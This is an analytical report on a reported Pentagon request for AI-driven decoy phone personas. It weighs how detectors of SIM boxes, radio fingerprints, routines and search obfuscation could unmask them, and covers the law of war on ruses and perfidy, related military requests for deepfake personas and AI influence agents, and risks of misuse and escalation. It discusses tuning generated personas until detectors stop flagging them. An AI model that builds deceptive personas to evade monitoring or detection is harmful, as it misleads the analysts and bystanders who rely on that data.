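Searches have found no published attempt to distinguish personas like the Pentagon's from real phone users. But mobile operators have spent years trying to detect a similar device, the SIM box, which is a rack of SIM cards and phone modems that fraudsters use to pass off international calls as cheap local ones. Operators block the cards in any SIM box they detect, so fraudsters try to make each card's activity look like an ordinary customer's.

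Researchers have proposed 15 ways of catching SIM boxes since 2011, and most of them sort customers by their call records. *Battle of Wits* (Kouam, Viana and Tchana, 2024) lists reported accuracies of 83% to 99.99% for these methods. But those figures came from private datasets, and nobody had described how sophisticated the fraud in them was. Its researchers therefore studied the functions of 94 SIM box products and tested existing detectors against simulated fraudsters. When 50 SIM cards used the most elaborate imitation, the detectors' precision and recall fell to zero, meaning they caught none of the fakes.

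Fifty SIM cards would fill 25 of the Pentagon's two-persona devices, so a military unit could match that scale. A persona would also be easier to disguise than a fraudster's card, because it doesn't have to carry anyone's calls. On the other hand, an operator has to search millions of customers, while an adversary watching one compound can study every phone there. Kouam and her co-authors also found that fraudsters struggle to imitate human movement, especially when the operator watches for a long time.

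Some fraudsters fake movement by keeping their SIM cards in one place and connecting them over the internet to modems in different districts, so that call records show a customer travelling around town. In *SigN*, Kouam, Viana and colleagues (2025) found that this setup slows the SIM card's reply to the challenge a network sends when a phone joins. On a laboratory 4G network, ordinary phones took 58 to 85 milliseconds on average to reply, while two SIM boxes with remote cards took about 1,640 and 2,120. Better engineering could shorten the delay, but two round trips across the internet would still add about 115 milliseconds.

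The same boxes took only about 71 milliseconds when the SIM card was inside them, so they looked normal. A decoy phone with its own SIM cards should pass this check too, but it can't move unless somebody carries it.

### What the radio signal gives away

Small manufacturing flaws in a transmitter's oscillators, mixers and amplifiers distort its signal slightly. Receivers compensate for these distortions, so they don't disturb a call, but software can measure them and use them as a fingerprint, as *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025) explains. An observer might notice that two personas with different device numbers share one transmitter, or that a persona's device number belongs to a phone model that never contains the kind of modem sending the signal.

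In *Supervised Device Charting with CSI Measurements from Commercial 5G NR User Equipments* (2026), Vasylyev, Zumegen and colleagues tested such fingerprints on six ordinary smartphones. They trained a neural network on five of them, then checked whether it placed each new signal among others from the same phone. It placed about 0.2% among another phone's signals on the same day, and about 7% the next day, after small changes to the laboratory. The sixth phone, a second iPhone 14 Pro, was not used in training. Including it raised the error rate to between 14% and 17%, because the network placed its signals close to those of the other iPhone 14 Pro.

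This suggests that fingerprints distinguish phone models better than individual phones of the same model. A decoy with a popular phone's modem would be harder to single out than one with an unusual modem. Two personas that share a modem would look alike, but so might two soldiers' phones of the same iPhone model.

The experiment took place in an area about four metres square with receivers at its corners. A listener outside a base would have a much harder time. *How Feasible are Passive Network Attacks on 5G Networks and Beyond?* (Mansour Bahar, Alayón Glazunov and Duvignau, 2025) reviews 44 studies and identifies several obstacles. 5G antennas aim much of their signal at the phone they are serving, encryption keeps an outsider from separating one user's traffic from another's, and mid-range radio equipment can't capture a full 100 MHz channel. Models trained on one device also work poorly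 on others. The review doesn't rule out such attacks, and a hostile network operator avoids most of these obstacles by using its own antennas and keys. The operator may also need to check fingerprints at only one tower, which would be far less work than checking them at every tower in a country.

If the device also imitated Wi-Fi, an adversary could combine readings from several receivers to recognise its transmitter. Mazokha, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *MobRFFI*, recognised Wi-Fi transmitters without using their addresses, which can be changed. Combining receivers raised accuracy across different days from 41% to 100%, though they tested only 12 to 24 devices in an indoor facility.

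A decoy could try to copy a real phone's fingerprint, and *Replicating the Signature* (2026) presents one method of impersonating another transmitter. Replaying a recorded signal isn't enough, because the replaying device adds its own flaws, according to *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025). Fingerprints can also change with heat, which would matter for a decoy left running in a desert tent. *Characterizing and Mitigating the Effects of Device Temperature on RF Fingerprinting Accuracy* (2026) examines this effect.

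### Personas that always move together

SIM-box detectors also look for clusters of SIM cards and for cards that stay in very few places. Decoy phones on a shelf fit both patterns. Suppose each real resident of the compound has a one-in-ten chance each day of leaving the local tower's area. After ten days, about 10 of the 28 people who stayed behind would not have left at all, so a persona that never moved would not stand out. After 30 days, only about one real resident and all twelve personas would still not have left.

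Carrying the box into town would fix this, but its two personas would then always travel together, and with the carrier's own phone unless the carrier left it behind. Soldiers also share cars, but not always with the same people. If two soldiers had an even chance of travelling together on each trip, the chance that they would share ten trips in a row would be about one in a thousand.

A unit could give each carrier a device with one active persona and have the carriers leave their own phones behind, but those phones would then stop moving. The unit could also pass a persona from a box at the compound to a second box in town, but the two boxes would have to share one SIM card, which would bring back the delay that gave away the SIM boxes.

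### Contacts, account histories and habits

Call records also show whom a phone contacts. Crude SIM boxes make many outgoing calls and receive none, but personas would more likely have too few contacts. The twelve personas at the compound would stand out if they called only each other, because real soldiers also call families, friends and banks. Twelve subscriptions that started in the same week would look odd too, particularly if one shop had sold them all.

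Messaging apps hide part of this, because the operator sees a phone exchanging data with the app company's servers but usually can't tell who is at the other end. Many real people rarely make ordinary calls now. But the pattern of app traffic can identify a user. *Smartphone User Fingerprinting on Wireless Traffic* (2025) reports 98.4% accuracy in telling 12 volunteers apart by their wireless traffic. That would be much harder among thousands of people, but a compound has only 40, so each persona would need its own app habits.

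A persona's daily movements may also be wrong in ways that are hard to predict. Li and colleagues, whose generator plans routines with a language model, ran two detectors on synthetic residents of a simulated Los Angeles. The first looks for visits at an unusual time or place. When a synthetic resident was paired at random with an original one, this detector rated the synthetic resident more suspicious 64% of the time for Li's generator and 88% to 90% of the time for two competing generators. The second looks for changes in a person's habits over time, and it did no better than guessing on Li's generator. A persona could therefore pass one detector and fail another that used the same data.

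For one competitor, the second detector rated the synthetic person as more suspicious than the original in only 34% of pairs, possibly because the synthetic people's routines changed too little. An adversary who noticed this could flag people who looked too normal.

### Checking whether anyone is there

An adversary who can see the compound may not need any of these methods. If a camera at the gate shows twelve people leaving while all 40 phones stay active inside, the adversary has reason to suspect that some of the phones are decoys.

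Researchers have automated more detailed comparisons. *Out-of-Sight Embodied Agents* (2025) describes earlier systems that combine cameras with wireless signals to identify or follow people. *Artificial Intelligence of Things* (2024) discusses Vi-Fi, which matches people in front of a depth camera to their smartphones, and *CorVS+* (2025) matches people's paths on video to sensor data in warehouses. A similar system could look for phones that match nobody. *WhoFi* (2025) uses no camera and recognises people by the way their bodies alter Wi-Fi signals, which can pass through walls. Similar equipment might show that nobody is in a room full of active phones.

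All of this requires sensors close to the people or phones, which would be harder to arrange on a military base than in a warehouse. Radio direction-finding is a more practical check. DARPA wanted foot soldiers to be able to use its spectrum tools to locate transmitters as well as identify them. An adversary with similar equipment might discover that several phones were transmitting from the same shelf.

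### How a search engine could filter out fake searches

TrackMeNot, a browser extension released in 2006, hides a person's web searches among fake ones. It takes its first fake searches from news feeds and similar sources, then gradually replaces them with words from the search engine's results, so each copy's fake searches move closer to its user's interests. It also sends related searches in bursts and clicks on some of the results, as a person would. In *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, Peddinti and Saxena measured how well a search engine could filter out the fakes.

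Researchers tested whether software could tell a person's real searches from fake ones generated by a program called TrackMeNot. They chose 60 people from three months of search logs that AOL published in 2006. For each person, they trained standard classification programs on the first two months of real searches and on 42,334 fake ones that TrackMeNot had produced in a week. They then tested the programs on the third month's searches, replayed while a separate copy of TrackMeNot ran alongside. On average, the programs recognised 48.88% of the real searches and mistook only 0.02% of the fakes for real ones. The share of real searches they recognised ranged from under 10% for some people to 100% for others.

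The average somewhat overstates how well a search engine would do. Going by the results Peddinti and Saxena list, it uses whichever of three programs did best, but a search engine would have to choose a program without knowing the answers. A fourth program averaged only about 21%. However, Peddinti and Saxena used off-the-shelf software with default settings, so a determined company could probably have improved on it.

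Sending more fakes made little difference. For one user, the best program found 56.25% of the real searches at every rate tested, up to ten fakes a minute. Having the right examples mattered more. Programs given one person's search history found none of the real searches made by three other people, and programs given no labelled examples couldn't separate real searches from fake ones either.

The comparison with phones is imperfect, and one difference favours the decoy, because the programs recognised searches by their words, which phone metadata doesn't contain. Given only the times of the searches, Peddinti and Saxena's programs found at most 14% of one user's real searches and 3% of another's.

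The adversary also has more evidence than a search engine does with TrackMeNot, which mixes fake searches into one person's real ones, so the search engine has to judge each search from a few words. A persona has its own subscription, so an adversary can judge it on several weeks of activity. The adversary also wouldn't necessarily need a particular soldier's history, since its task is to tell personas from real phones in general.

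The adversary would still need examples of what the decoys produce, which it could get by capturing a device, or by buying one if the company sold a civilian version. Every copy of TrackMeNot generates its own fake searches, yet the output of a single copy was enough to recognise the fakes from 60 others. Giving each decoy phone different personas may therefore offer little protection if they all run the same software.

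TrackMeNot's developers later redesigned it, and they acknowledge in *TrackMeNot* (2011) that the first versions were fairly simple and gave no strong guarantee of privacy. Houssiau writes in *Web Privacy* that a separate review found flaws in every such tool it evaluated, and that some developers have replied that they mainly want to protest against data collection. A military unit couldn't give that answer, because it needs its decoys to fool an adversary.

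### How often would a flag be right?

Peddinti and Saxena conclude that a search labelled as real very probably was real, but that may not hold when fakes greatly outnumber real searches. The copy of TrackMeNot they used for training sent fakes at a rate of about 181,000 a month. Mistaking 0.02% of those for real would produce about 36 false matches a month, while most AOL users made fewer than 100 real searches in three months.

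An adversary looking for personas has the reverse problem, because real phones usually outnumber personas. The following figures are illustrative. Twelve people leave the 40-phone compound with their phones, and six devices with two personas each replace them. A detector catches 80% of personas and wrongly flags 5% of real phones. The share of its flags that are right is:

(0.8 × personas) ÷ (0.8 × personas + 0.05 × real phones)

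The detector flags 80% of personas and 5% of real phones, whether it is used at the compound or across a city. At the compound, it flags an average of 9.6 of the 12 personas and 1.4 of the 28 real phones, so 87% of its flags are right. In a city with 100,000 phones and the same 12 personas, it still flags 9.6 personas but also about 5,000 real phones, so only 0.2% of its flags are right.

The adversary can improve these odds by searching a smaller area or by repeating the check. The table is based on the assumptions that the 12 personas are always among the phones searched and that the detector's errors on one day are unrelated to its errors on another.

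| Phones searched | Rule for flagging a phone | Personas flagged | Real phones flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | One check | 9.6 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | One check | 9.6 | 49 | 16% |
| 200 | One check | 9.6 | 9.4 | 51% |
| 40 | One check | 9.6 | 1.4 | 87% |
| 100,000 | Suspicious on both of 2 days | 7.7 | 250 | 3% |
| 100,000 | Suspicious on all of 3 days | 6.1 | 12.5 | 33% |
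| 100,000 | Suspicious on at least 5 of 7 days | 10.2 | 0.6 | 94% |

Even after a week, the detector would be less able than it seems to find a dozen personas in a whole city, because it would tend to repeat its errors. A night-shift nurse who looks odd on Monday will probably look odd on Thursday. If 1% of the city's real phones looked suspicious every day, about 1,000 of them would stay on the list no matter how long the adversary watched. Even if the detector caught all twelve personas, only about 1.2% of the phones it flagged would be decoys. The adversary would need a different kind of evidence, such as a radio fingerprint or a camera, to clear the nurse.

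The adversary may not need to know which phones are personas, either. If there were no decoys at the compound, the detector would flag about two of the 40 phones by mistake. Eleven flags would strongly suggest that the unit was using decoys, even if one or two of the flags were wrong. The adversary could also subtract the eleven flagged phones from the 40 to estimate that 29 people were there, one more than the actual 28.

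### Doubt, delay and the cost of getting caught

A persona only has to pass as human while the team it covers for is away. If the best available detector needs at least five days of suspicious activity to flag a phone, a team that leaves for three days will be back before the detector flags its decoys, but a ten-day absence would be riskier.

Decoys can also waste an analyst's time. At ten minutes each, checking the roughly 5,000 flags in the city would take about 835 hours, while checking the eleven at the compound would take less than two. The delay therefore mainly helps a unit that the adversary hasn't located, but the Pentagon's examples include facilities that an adversary may already be watching.

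Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, argues that a decoy either creates a false picture or, at worst, uses up some of the adversary's attention before the adversary rejects it. Maurin runs a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and he describes both outcomes as hypotheses. He also expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise a known fake.

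His own experience shows how a deception can work even when the enemy checks it. On 5 January 2025, at a command post in Pokrovsk, Ukraine, he pretended over the radio to be in a nearby trench and asked for help. The Ukrainians didn't know who held the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers and an unarmed person, apparently a prisoner, coming out of a bunker to search the trench. The soldiers would have found no Ukrainian there, but by looking they revealed that the Russians held the position. But a unit would learn nothing from an enemy analyst who quietly checked a phone decoy on a computer.

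An adversary who identifies decoys meant to hide a departure can work out how many phones belong to real people, and also learns that the unit wanted to hide something. If the unit runs decoys only during missions, finding one is as informative as finding that all the phones have gone silent. Running them all year would make a discovery less revealing, but it would also give the adversary more data to study. The adversary could also link two bases if the same device's radio fingerprint appeared at one in March and at the other in June.

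According to the 2024 study by Kouam and colleagues, some SIM-box fraudsters deliberately let operators find a few SIM cards that behave naively, so that the operators learn to look for the wrong signs. A unit could let an adversary find a few crude personas for the same reason. But the adversary would then know for certain that the unit was using decoys, and might look harder.

### What would show that a decoy defeats advanced AI?

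A convincing test would need a skilled opposing team that didn't know which phones were decoys. The team should have what a capable adversary might have, including the operator's full records, several weeks of earlier data, current AI models and a captured device. In some trials, a group would leave a compound while decoys replaced it. In others, a group would leave without decoys, or nobody would leave. Each day, the opposing team would estimate the chance that a group had gone.

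The most useful result would be the number of departures the team missed or noticed too late, compared with the number in the trials without decoys. The number of personas it unmasked would be less useful, because eleven flags can reveal a departure even when the team can't tell which of them are right. The trials in which nobody left would show whether the team was raising the alarm every time.

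Such a test would take many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a device hides at least 80% of departures, the opposing team would have to miss 14 in a row. If the team noticed one, the device would have to hide 21 of 22. Each trial could take weeks, because behavioural tracking depends on long observation. In its call for spectrum tools, DARPA asked companies to state how long a tool would have to observe before producing a particular insight. A decoy's developers could likewise report how many days its personas go undetected, which would give a commander more information than a pass or fail.

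A passing test result would also go out of date. Companies can adjust a decoy until it beats a known detector, as Li's generator beat one of two, without making it any harder for a new detector to catch. The SIM-box detectors had the reverse problem, since they scored well on older fraud but their scores fell sharply against better imitation. Kouam and her co-authors recommend treating detection as a continuing game in which each side changes its methods. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, describes a project to build a simulated network where researchers can experiment with AI detection of large banks of SIM cards. A similar simulation could let the Pentagon retest its personas whenever detectors improved, as long as it kept some of the detectors secret from the companies.

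Retesting wouldn't protect records an adversary had already stored. An operator can keep its logs for years and run a better detector on them later. That would be too late to stop the mission, but the adversary could learn when a unit had used decoys, how long its teams had been away, and what to look for next time.

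## Is it lawful, and what are the objections?

Armies may deceive each other in wartime, and the main treaty on the subject lists decoys as a permitted trick. Whether a phone decoy would be legal depends mostly on whom its personas imitate and what the unit does while the enemy believes they are real. The legality of peacetime use on another country's network is less clear, because local criminal law applies there and nobody seems to have published a legal analysis of invented subscribers.

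### Ruses and perfidy

The wartime rule is in Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It permits ruses, which are acts meant to mislead an enemy without breaking the law of war, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means persuading him that the law protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else, while intending to betray that belief. A soldier commits perfidy if he waves a white flag and then shoots the people who come to accept his surrender. The article's examples of perfidy include pretending to be a civilian, according to the text reproduced by the Case Matrix Network.

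The United States is not a party to the Protocol. But Price (2020) notes in the *Harvard National Security Journal* that lawyers generally regard the Protocol's rule on perfidy as customary law, which binds even states that have not ratified the treaty. The Hague Regulations of 1907 also prohibit killing or wounding an enemy "treacherously".

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual makes much the same distinction. *FM 6-27* (2019), a handbook for the US Army and Marine Corps, restates the manual's rules and gives a longer list of lawful ruses, including decoys, making a small force look large, sending false messages, and increasing or reducing message traffic. A box that keeps a compound's phone traffic steady while a team is away fits that list well.

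The two versions differ most clearly on capture. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, the Red Cross considers it illegal under customary law to capture an enemy by perfidy, while the US manual suggests this may be allowed. Most NATO allies have ratified the Protocol, so an American and a German soldier on a joint raid to capture someone could be bound by different rules.

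The ban protects people who are not fighting. If soldiers learn that apparent civilians or surrendering enemies often turn out to be attackers, they will be more reluctant to spare people who really are civilians or surrendering.

### Three ways to use twelve personas

In the earlier example of the compound with 40 phones, twelve soldiers leave, and twelve personas that behave like soldiers replace them in the operator's records. This is an ordinary ruse. The enemy may lawfully attack soldiers, so it hasn't been tricked into granting anyone protection. It is still a ruse if the soldiers left to ambush the same enemy, because the law of war allows surprise.

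Now suppose the twelve soldiers move into a house in a nearby town and their device makes the house look like the home of a few local families. The enemy would wrongly treat the occupants as protected from attack, which meets much of the definition of perfidy. But if the team only hides or watches, it has not killed, injured or captured anyone. *FM 6-27* lists feigning civilian status for spying or sabotage among the deceptions that the law of war does not prohibit, but warns that people who use them can be prosecuted under the enemy's own laws.

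An older distinction complicates this case. Price quotes the view that a soldier may use camouflage to blend into a man-made background, such as a city, but may not pose as a civilian to hide in a crowd. He argues that the distinction almost vanishes in computer networks, because nearly everything there is civilian and blending in means looking civilian. A mobile network is similar, since a persona that looks like an ordinary phone user will look like a civilian almost anywhere outside a base.

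In the third case, an enemy patrol holds its fire because the phone data shows families in the house, and the team shoots and kills two of the patrol from a window. If the team planned it that way, this is perfidy under both the treaty and the US rules, because the team made a false claim to protection, intended to exploit it, and killed people who had relied on it. If the team had only blown up an empty vehicle, it would not be perfidy, because the ban does not cover damage to property.

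Most real cases would be harder to judge than the one at the window. *FM 6-27* requires a close connection in time between the treacherous act and the killing, and the deaths have to result from the deception. A patrol that never looked at the phone data, or that failed to notice the house, was not relying on the personas. A prosecutor would have to show what the enemy believed, and the same difficulty makes it hard to tell whether a decoy has worked. *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) proposes making the attempt an offence as well, which would avoid part of this problem.

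Imitating aid workers is riskier than imitating ordinary residents. The ban on misusing the red cross and similar emblems is absolute, so it can be violated even if no one is hurt. What counts as using an emblem in data is less clear. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts could not agree whether sending email from a false "@icrc.org" address would break the rule. A SIM card registered to a Red Cross office would raise the same question, and a unit could avoid the question by not creating such a persona.

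### Can anyone commit perfidy against a computer?

Lawyers disagree about whether fooling a machine, as the Pentagon hopes to do, can count as perfidy at all.

The *Tallinn* experts considered an attacker who sends malicious software to an enemy official's pacemaker, which accepts it as a genuine update and then malfunctions. Most thought this would be perfidy. Price sides with the minority, who said confidence requires a human being. Computers process information but do not believe anything, and both US military commission law and the International Criminal Court's definition of the crime refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". He adds that a broader ban would greatly restrict cyber operations but add little protection, since other rules already cover hospitals, civilians and their equipment.

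In *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, Velenczei (2025) asked whether the software in autonomous weapons can form the belief and trust that the definition of perfidy seems to require. In June 2026, Velenczei, Samuel White and Jonathan Kwik argued in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* that deceiving such software can be perfidy even if it can't believe or trust anything. In their view, the test is whether a false signal makes the enemy's system hold back as the law requires, and whether the attacker then exploits that restraint to harm people. Otherwise, an army that programmed its weapons to respect civilians would be easier to attack than one that didn't, which would give armies a reason to stop programming that restraint.

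One of their examples is similar to a phone persona. A program might decide that something deserves protection because its traffic metadata resembles a humanitarian organisation's, even though nobody has displayed an emblem. They think deliberately producing such metadata in order to attack could be perfidy.

Price is more convincing on the wording of the rule, and the other three on its purpose. But the disagreement may matter less for phone decoys than it seems. An analyst's software would usually report to an officer, who would decide whether to fire. If the officer believed the report, the decoy would have deceived a person, and Price accepts that this person need not be the one killed. The two views lead to different conclusions only when the software withholds fire without anyone reading its assessment.

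White, Kwik and Velenczei leave open what happens when nobody intended the deception. This could happen with personas if a company keeps adjusting its generator until a detector stops flagging the results. The generator might end up copying the shifts of clinic staff because the detector rarely flags that pattern, even though no one asked for fake medics. A unit would need to check whom its personas resemble before using them, and the people checking would have to know what a local clinic's phone traffic looks like.

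### People near the decoy

A lawful ruse can still get bystanders killed. The American brigade in Germany wanted the other side to fire at its inflatable guns. A box that imitates a dozen soldiers could likewise attract shellfire, and it might be in a block of flats.

*FM 6-27* tells commanders operating near civilians to take reasonable steps to keep military units apart from them. It also prohibits placing troops among civilians solely to use the civilians as a shield. These passages are about forces, and a decoy is equipment, but it puts the neighbours in the same danger. The handbook treats military equipment as a lawful target wherever it is, and a civilian building can become a target through military use. A unit that puts a decoy in someone's flat might therefore give the enemy a legal argument for attacking the building.

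The enemy would still have to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Decoys distort that calculation. Say there are six soldiers and ten civilians in a building, and the unit adds 12 soldier personas. An enemy that trusts the phone data expects to hit 18 soldiers instead of six, and might order a strike that it would otherwise have rejected as excessive. This puts the ten civilians in more danger.

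Civilian personas would instead tend to discourage an attack, because the building would seem to hold more civilians, whom the enemy must try to spare. That might protect the real residents for a while. But if the enemy discovered the deception, it would have a reason to ignore civilian phones near every American position, including those of real families.

Attackers also have duties. In July 2023 the Pentagon tightened its rules by adding a section on feasible precautions for checking targets, according to the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). Under the revised manual, US forces must presume that people and objects are civilian "unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives". *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) calls the presumption a mistake that could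 endanger civilians and troops. The presumption governs American attacks, so a unit setting out decoys cannot assume that the other side will check its targets as carefully.

The simplest precaution is to keep boxes that imitate soldiers well away from homes, on military sites or empty ground. This is manageable for the router-sized version, but someone carrying the puck-sized one may take it onto a bus.

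Someone also has to enforce such precautions. In *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Human Rights Watch accuses the department of deliberately weakening its legal safeguards under Secretary Pete Hegseth. It cites the replacement of the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and the abolition of teams that worked to limit civilian harm. Human Rights Watch was writing about combat in general, months before the decoy request, but where to put a decoy is the sort of decision those lawyers and teams would have reviewed.

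### On a foreign network in peacetime

Article 37 permits decoys, but outside an armed conflict that doesn't help a soldier who has broken the host country's telecom law. Peck's article does not say whether the department has examined the law on putting invented subscribers on foreign networks.

The most obvious difficulty is getting SIM cards. Most countries require identification to buy a prepaid card, and Germany, which hosts more American troops than any other country in Europe, has done so since 2017. A unit that wanted twelve local subscriptions could register them to its own soldiers, but the operator would then know whose they are. It could use false papers, which is normally a crime, or ask local people to buy the cards, which could get those people arrested. Roaming American cards would avoid local registration, but their country code would make them conspicuous.

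Changing device numbers can also raise legal problems. In Britain, changing a phone's device number without the manufacturer's permission has been an offence since 2002. A decoy that took on a new device number for each persona might break this law, though one built from unmodified phone modems might not.

An allied government could give permission. US forces in NATO countries have a treaty duty to respect local law, and a host government can often authorise things that would be illegal for a private person. But the unit would be asking the government to approve deceiving a mobile operator in its own country. If the unit suspected that an adversary had people inside the operator, the government would have to hide the plan from the operator, and every official who knew about it could leak it.

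An unfriendly country would not give the Pentagon permission to use the device. Anyone caught with it there could face charges of fraud or espionage, and few soldiers have diplomatic immunity.

International law is less definite. No treaty generally bans peacetime spying, and governments disagree about whether an unauthorised operation on another state's network violates its sovereignty when it does no damage. Britain has said no separate rule prohibits such operations, while France takes a stricter view. Under the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, states are free to run their own military radio equipment but should avoid harmful interference as far as possible. A dozen extra phones would cause almost no interference, and the operator would make a small profit if their bills were paid. A lawyer could therefore argue that no one is harmed, or that false entries in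 a company's subscriber records are themselves a harm. No court or government appears to have settled the point.

### Two other requests for invented people

US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) has asked for invented people before, for quite different purposes.

In 2024, the Pentagon's Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which runs some of the most secret American missions, published a 76-page list of technology it wanted. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* reports that in one entry, JSOC asked for online personas that look like unique people but do not exist. Each would come with several facial expressions, photographs good enough for an identity document, and "selfie" videos with matching fake backgrounds. Social media algorithms must not be able to detect that the videos were fake. According to the document, special operations troops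 would use the personas to gather information from public online forums.

The 2025 request was about persuading foreign audiences. *U.S. Wants AI Propaganda to "Suppress Dissenting Arguments"* (Biddle, 2025) describes a list of things SOCOM wanted to buy over the next five to seven years. The list included a system of AI agents with specialised roles that would "increase the scale of influence operations", because SOCOM said the internet moves too fast for military staff to keep up.

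| Request | Who is meant to be deceived | By what |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy phone, 2026 | Analysts who study phone metadata, and their AI | Signals and routines of invented phone users |
| JSOC, 2024 | Social media users and the platforms' detection software | Faces, voices, videos and profiles of invented people |
| SOCOM, 2025 | Foreign audiences | Messages that AI agents write and spread, which may hide who is behind them |

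The last row needs some care, because propaganda can be true. The audience may be deceived only about who is talking to them.

All three documents describe what the military wanted, and none shows that it got any of it. But the US military has used fake social media accounts. In 2022, Meta and Twitter removed a propaganda network that CENTCOM operated, and some of its accounts had AI-generated profile pictures. Reuters reported in 2024 on a campaign that used fake users to undermine foreign confidence in China's Covid vaccine. Members of the public read those posts, whereas a phone persona has no readers. If it works, it deceives only the people studying soldiers' phones and possibly the operator's engineers.

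### A wider loss of trust

Searches have found no criticism of the phone project itself. The objections below come from people discussing other kinds of AI deception or from the facts already described, and some of these objections apply poorly to phone decoys.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the technology JSOC wanted had "no legitimate use cases besides deception". She expected American use to embolden other militaries and make it harder for everyone to tell what is true. Daniel Byman, a professor of security studies at Georgetown University, worried about hypocrisy. He said much of the US government wants the public to believe it tells the truth, while other parts have the job of deceiving people. He also wondered whether Americans would become more suspicious of their own government.

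Khlaaf's first point applies to the decoy phone too, since the device exists only to deceive. But so does an inflatable tank, and the law of war has long accepted those. Byman's concern about public trust is weaker here, because a decoy phone conveys nothing to the public.

SOCOM spokesperson Dan Lessard told Biddle that, in its influence work, the command's AI tools require human oversight and its online operations follow US law and do not target the American public. Biddle notes that the last point is difficult to guarantee on the internet. It would be easier to guarantee for phone personas, because they would register on particular cell towers.

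The decoys could still affect the public, because planners, disaster agencies and map services use phone data to estimate where people are. The wagon of phones in Berlin reportedly diverted traffic. Twelve personas at a military base would not, but several hundred in a small town might. After an earthquake, a rescue service that relied on phone counts could waste time looking for people who do not exist. A unit could reduce this risk by switching its decoys off in an emergency, but that would reveal them.

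### American warnings about the same methods

American officials have repeatedly warned about AI deception by others. According to The Intercept, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency called synthetic media a growing challenge in September 2023. In 2024, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit sought help against deepfakes because adversaries were using them for deception and fraud.

The most recent prominent warning came from SOCOM's commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, at a symposium in Honolulu in August 2026. According to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, Bradley said hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. He feared that doubt about what is true would make it harder for the United States to build the "unity of effort" needed to deter or resist an attack. His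 staff had played jokes with content that an outsider probably couldn't have recognized as AI-made.

SOCOM is open to a charge of hypocrisy because it had asked for convincing fake people two years earlier. One reply is that armies routinely warn against weapons they also use. Bradley was also talking about fabricated content that misleads leaders and the public, not about phone metadata. The Modern War Institute's related warning about generative AI, that the US military must prepare for a time when it can't trust visual proof, doesn't concern phone metadata either.

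Khlaaf's prediction that others will copy the United States is harder to dismiss. American forces and intelligence agencies also study phone data, and the Pentagon buys location records from brokers. If the method works, an enemy could surround a missile launcher with the phones of invented families, and US forces would have to decide whether to presume the families were real. A military that relies heavily on such data and tries to follow the civilian presumption could lose more from the spread of phone decoys than one that does neither. Still, SIM-box fraudsters built similar equipment without the Pentagon's help, so holding back might only delay the problem.

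### Criminal use of a civilian version

The solicitation suggests that companies could use the technology against commercial spies. If it is sold commercially, criminals might buy it too, though no published assessment of criminal misuse has turned up. Police rely on phone records to place suspects near a crime. A burglar can already leave a phone at home as a crude alibi, and software that kept the phone browsing and messaging all evening would make the alibi more convincing. Fraudsters could use simulated phone users to open accounts or evade the systems that phone operators use to detect SIM boxes.

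Criminals don't need the Pentagon for the hardware, since companies already sell SIM boxes. In 2025, British ministers proposed a ban on possessing, without a good reason, devices that take five or more SIM cards. Such a ban might cover a decoy with five personas but not one with four, which shows how hard it would be to write a rule that caught only fraudsters. A civilian version would add the behaviour software, which is also the easiest part to copy once it has leaked.

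A company could sell only to customers it had checked, keep the schedules on its own servers, and give investigators with a warrant a list of its personas. These measures would stop a casual criminal, but a foreign intelligence service would want to steal the list, so the military version would need to stay entirely separate.

### The risk of miscalculation

Defense One's headline says AI deception raises the chances of a large conflict. Bradley's quoted remarks are about trust and deterrence, and don't go that far. Still, phone decoys could plausibly make a crisis worse, given the earlier example of a unit that locks its phones away before most missions.

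An observer there who saw the phones active as usual could lower their estimate of the chance of a mission from 5% to about 0.6%. If the observer knew that the unit used decoys to fill nine out of ten silent days, the same activity would lower the estimate only to about 4.6%. Losing that reassurance hardly matters when the mission is a raid by twelve people. It could matter a great deal if the observer were a nuclear-armed government looking for signs of a surprise attack during a crisis, and had learned that American bases could look calm when they weren't.

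Decoys that imitate a troop build-up are more directly dangerous. An adversary that detects what look like several hundred soldiers' phones arriving near its border may strike first, even though the soldiers don't exist. The passages Peck quotes are about hiding routines and facilities, which is less provocative, but a box that can add twelve personas to an occupied compound can also simulate troops where there are none.

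On the other side, a government that fears a surprise attack would also watch satellites, aircraft, ships and diplomatic channels, and would be reckless to act on phone data alone. Concealment can also prevent violence, since an adversary who can't tell when a base is half empty will find it harder to time an attack. How these effects balance would depend on where the decoys were and who was watching. Using them to cover a patrol is much less risky than using them near a rival's nuclear forces, and it would be reasonable to require approval from much higher up for the latter.
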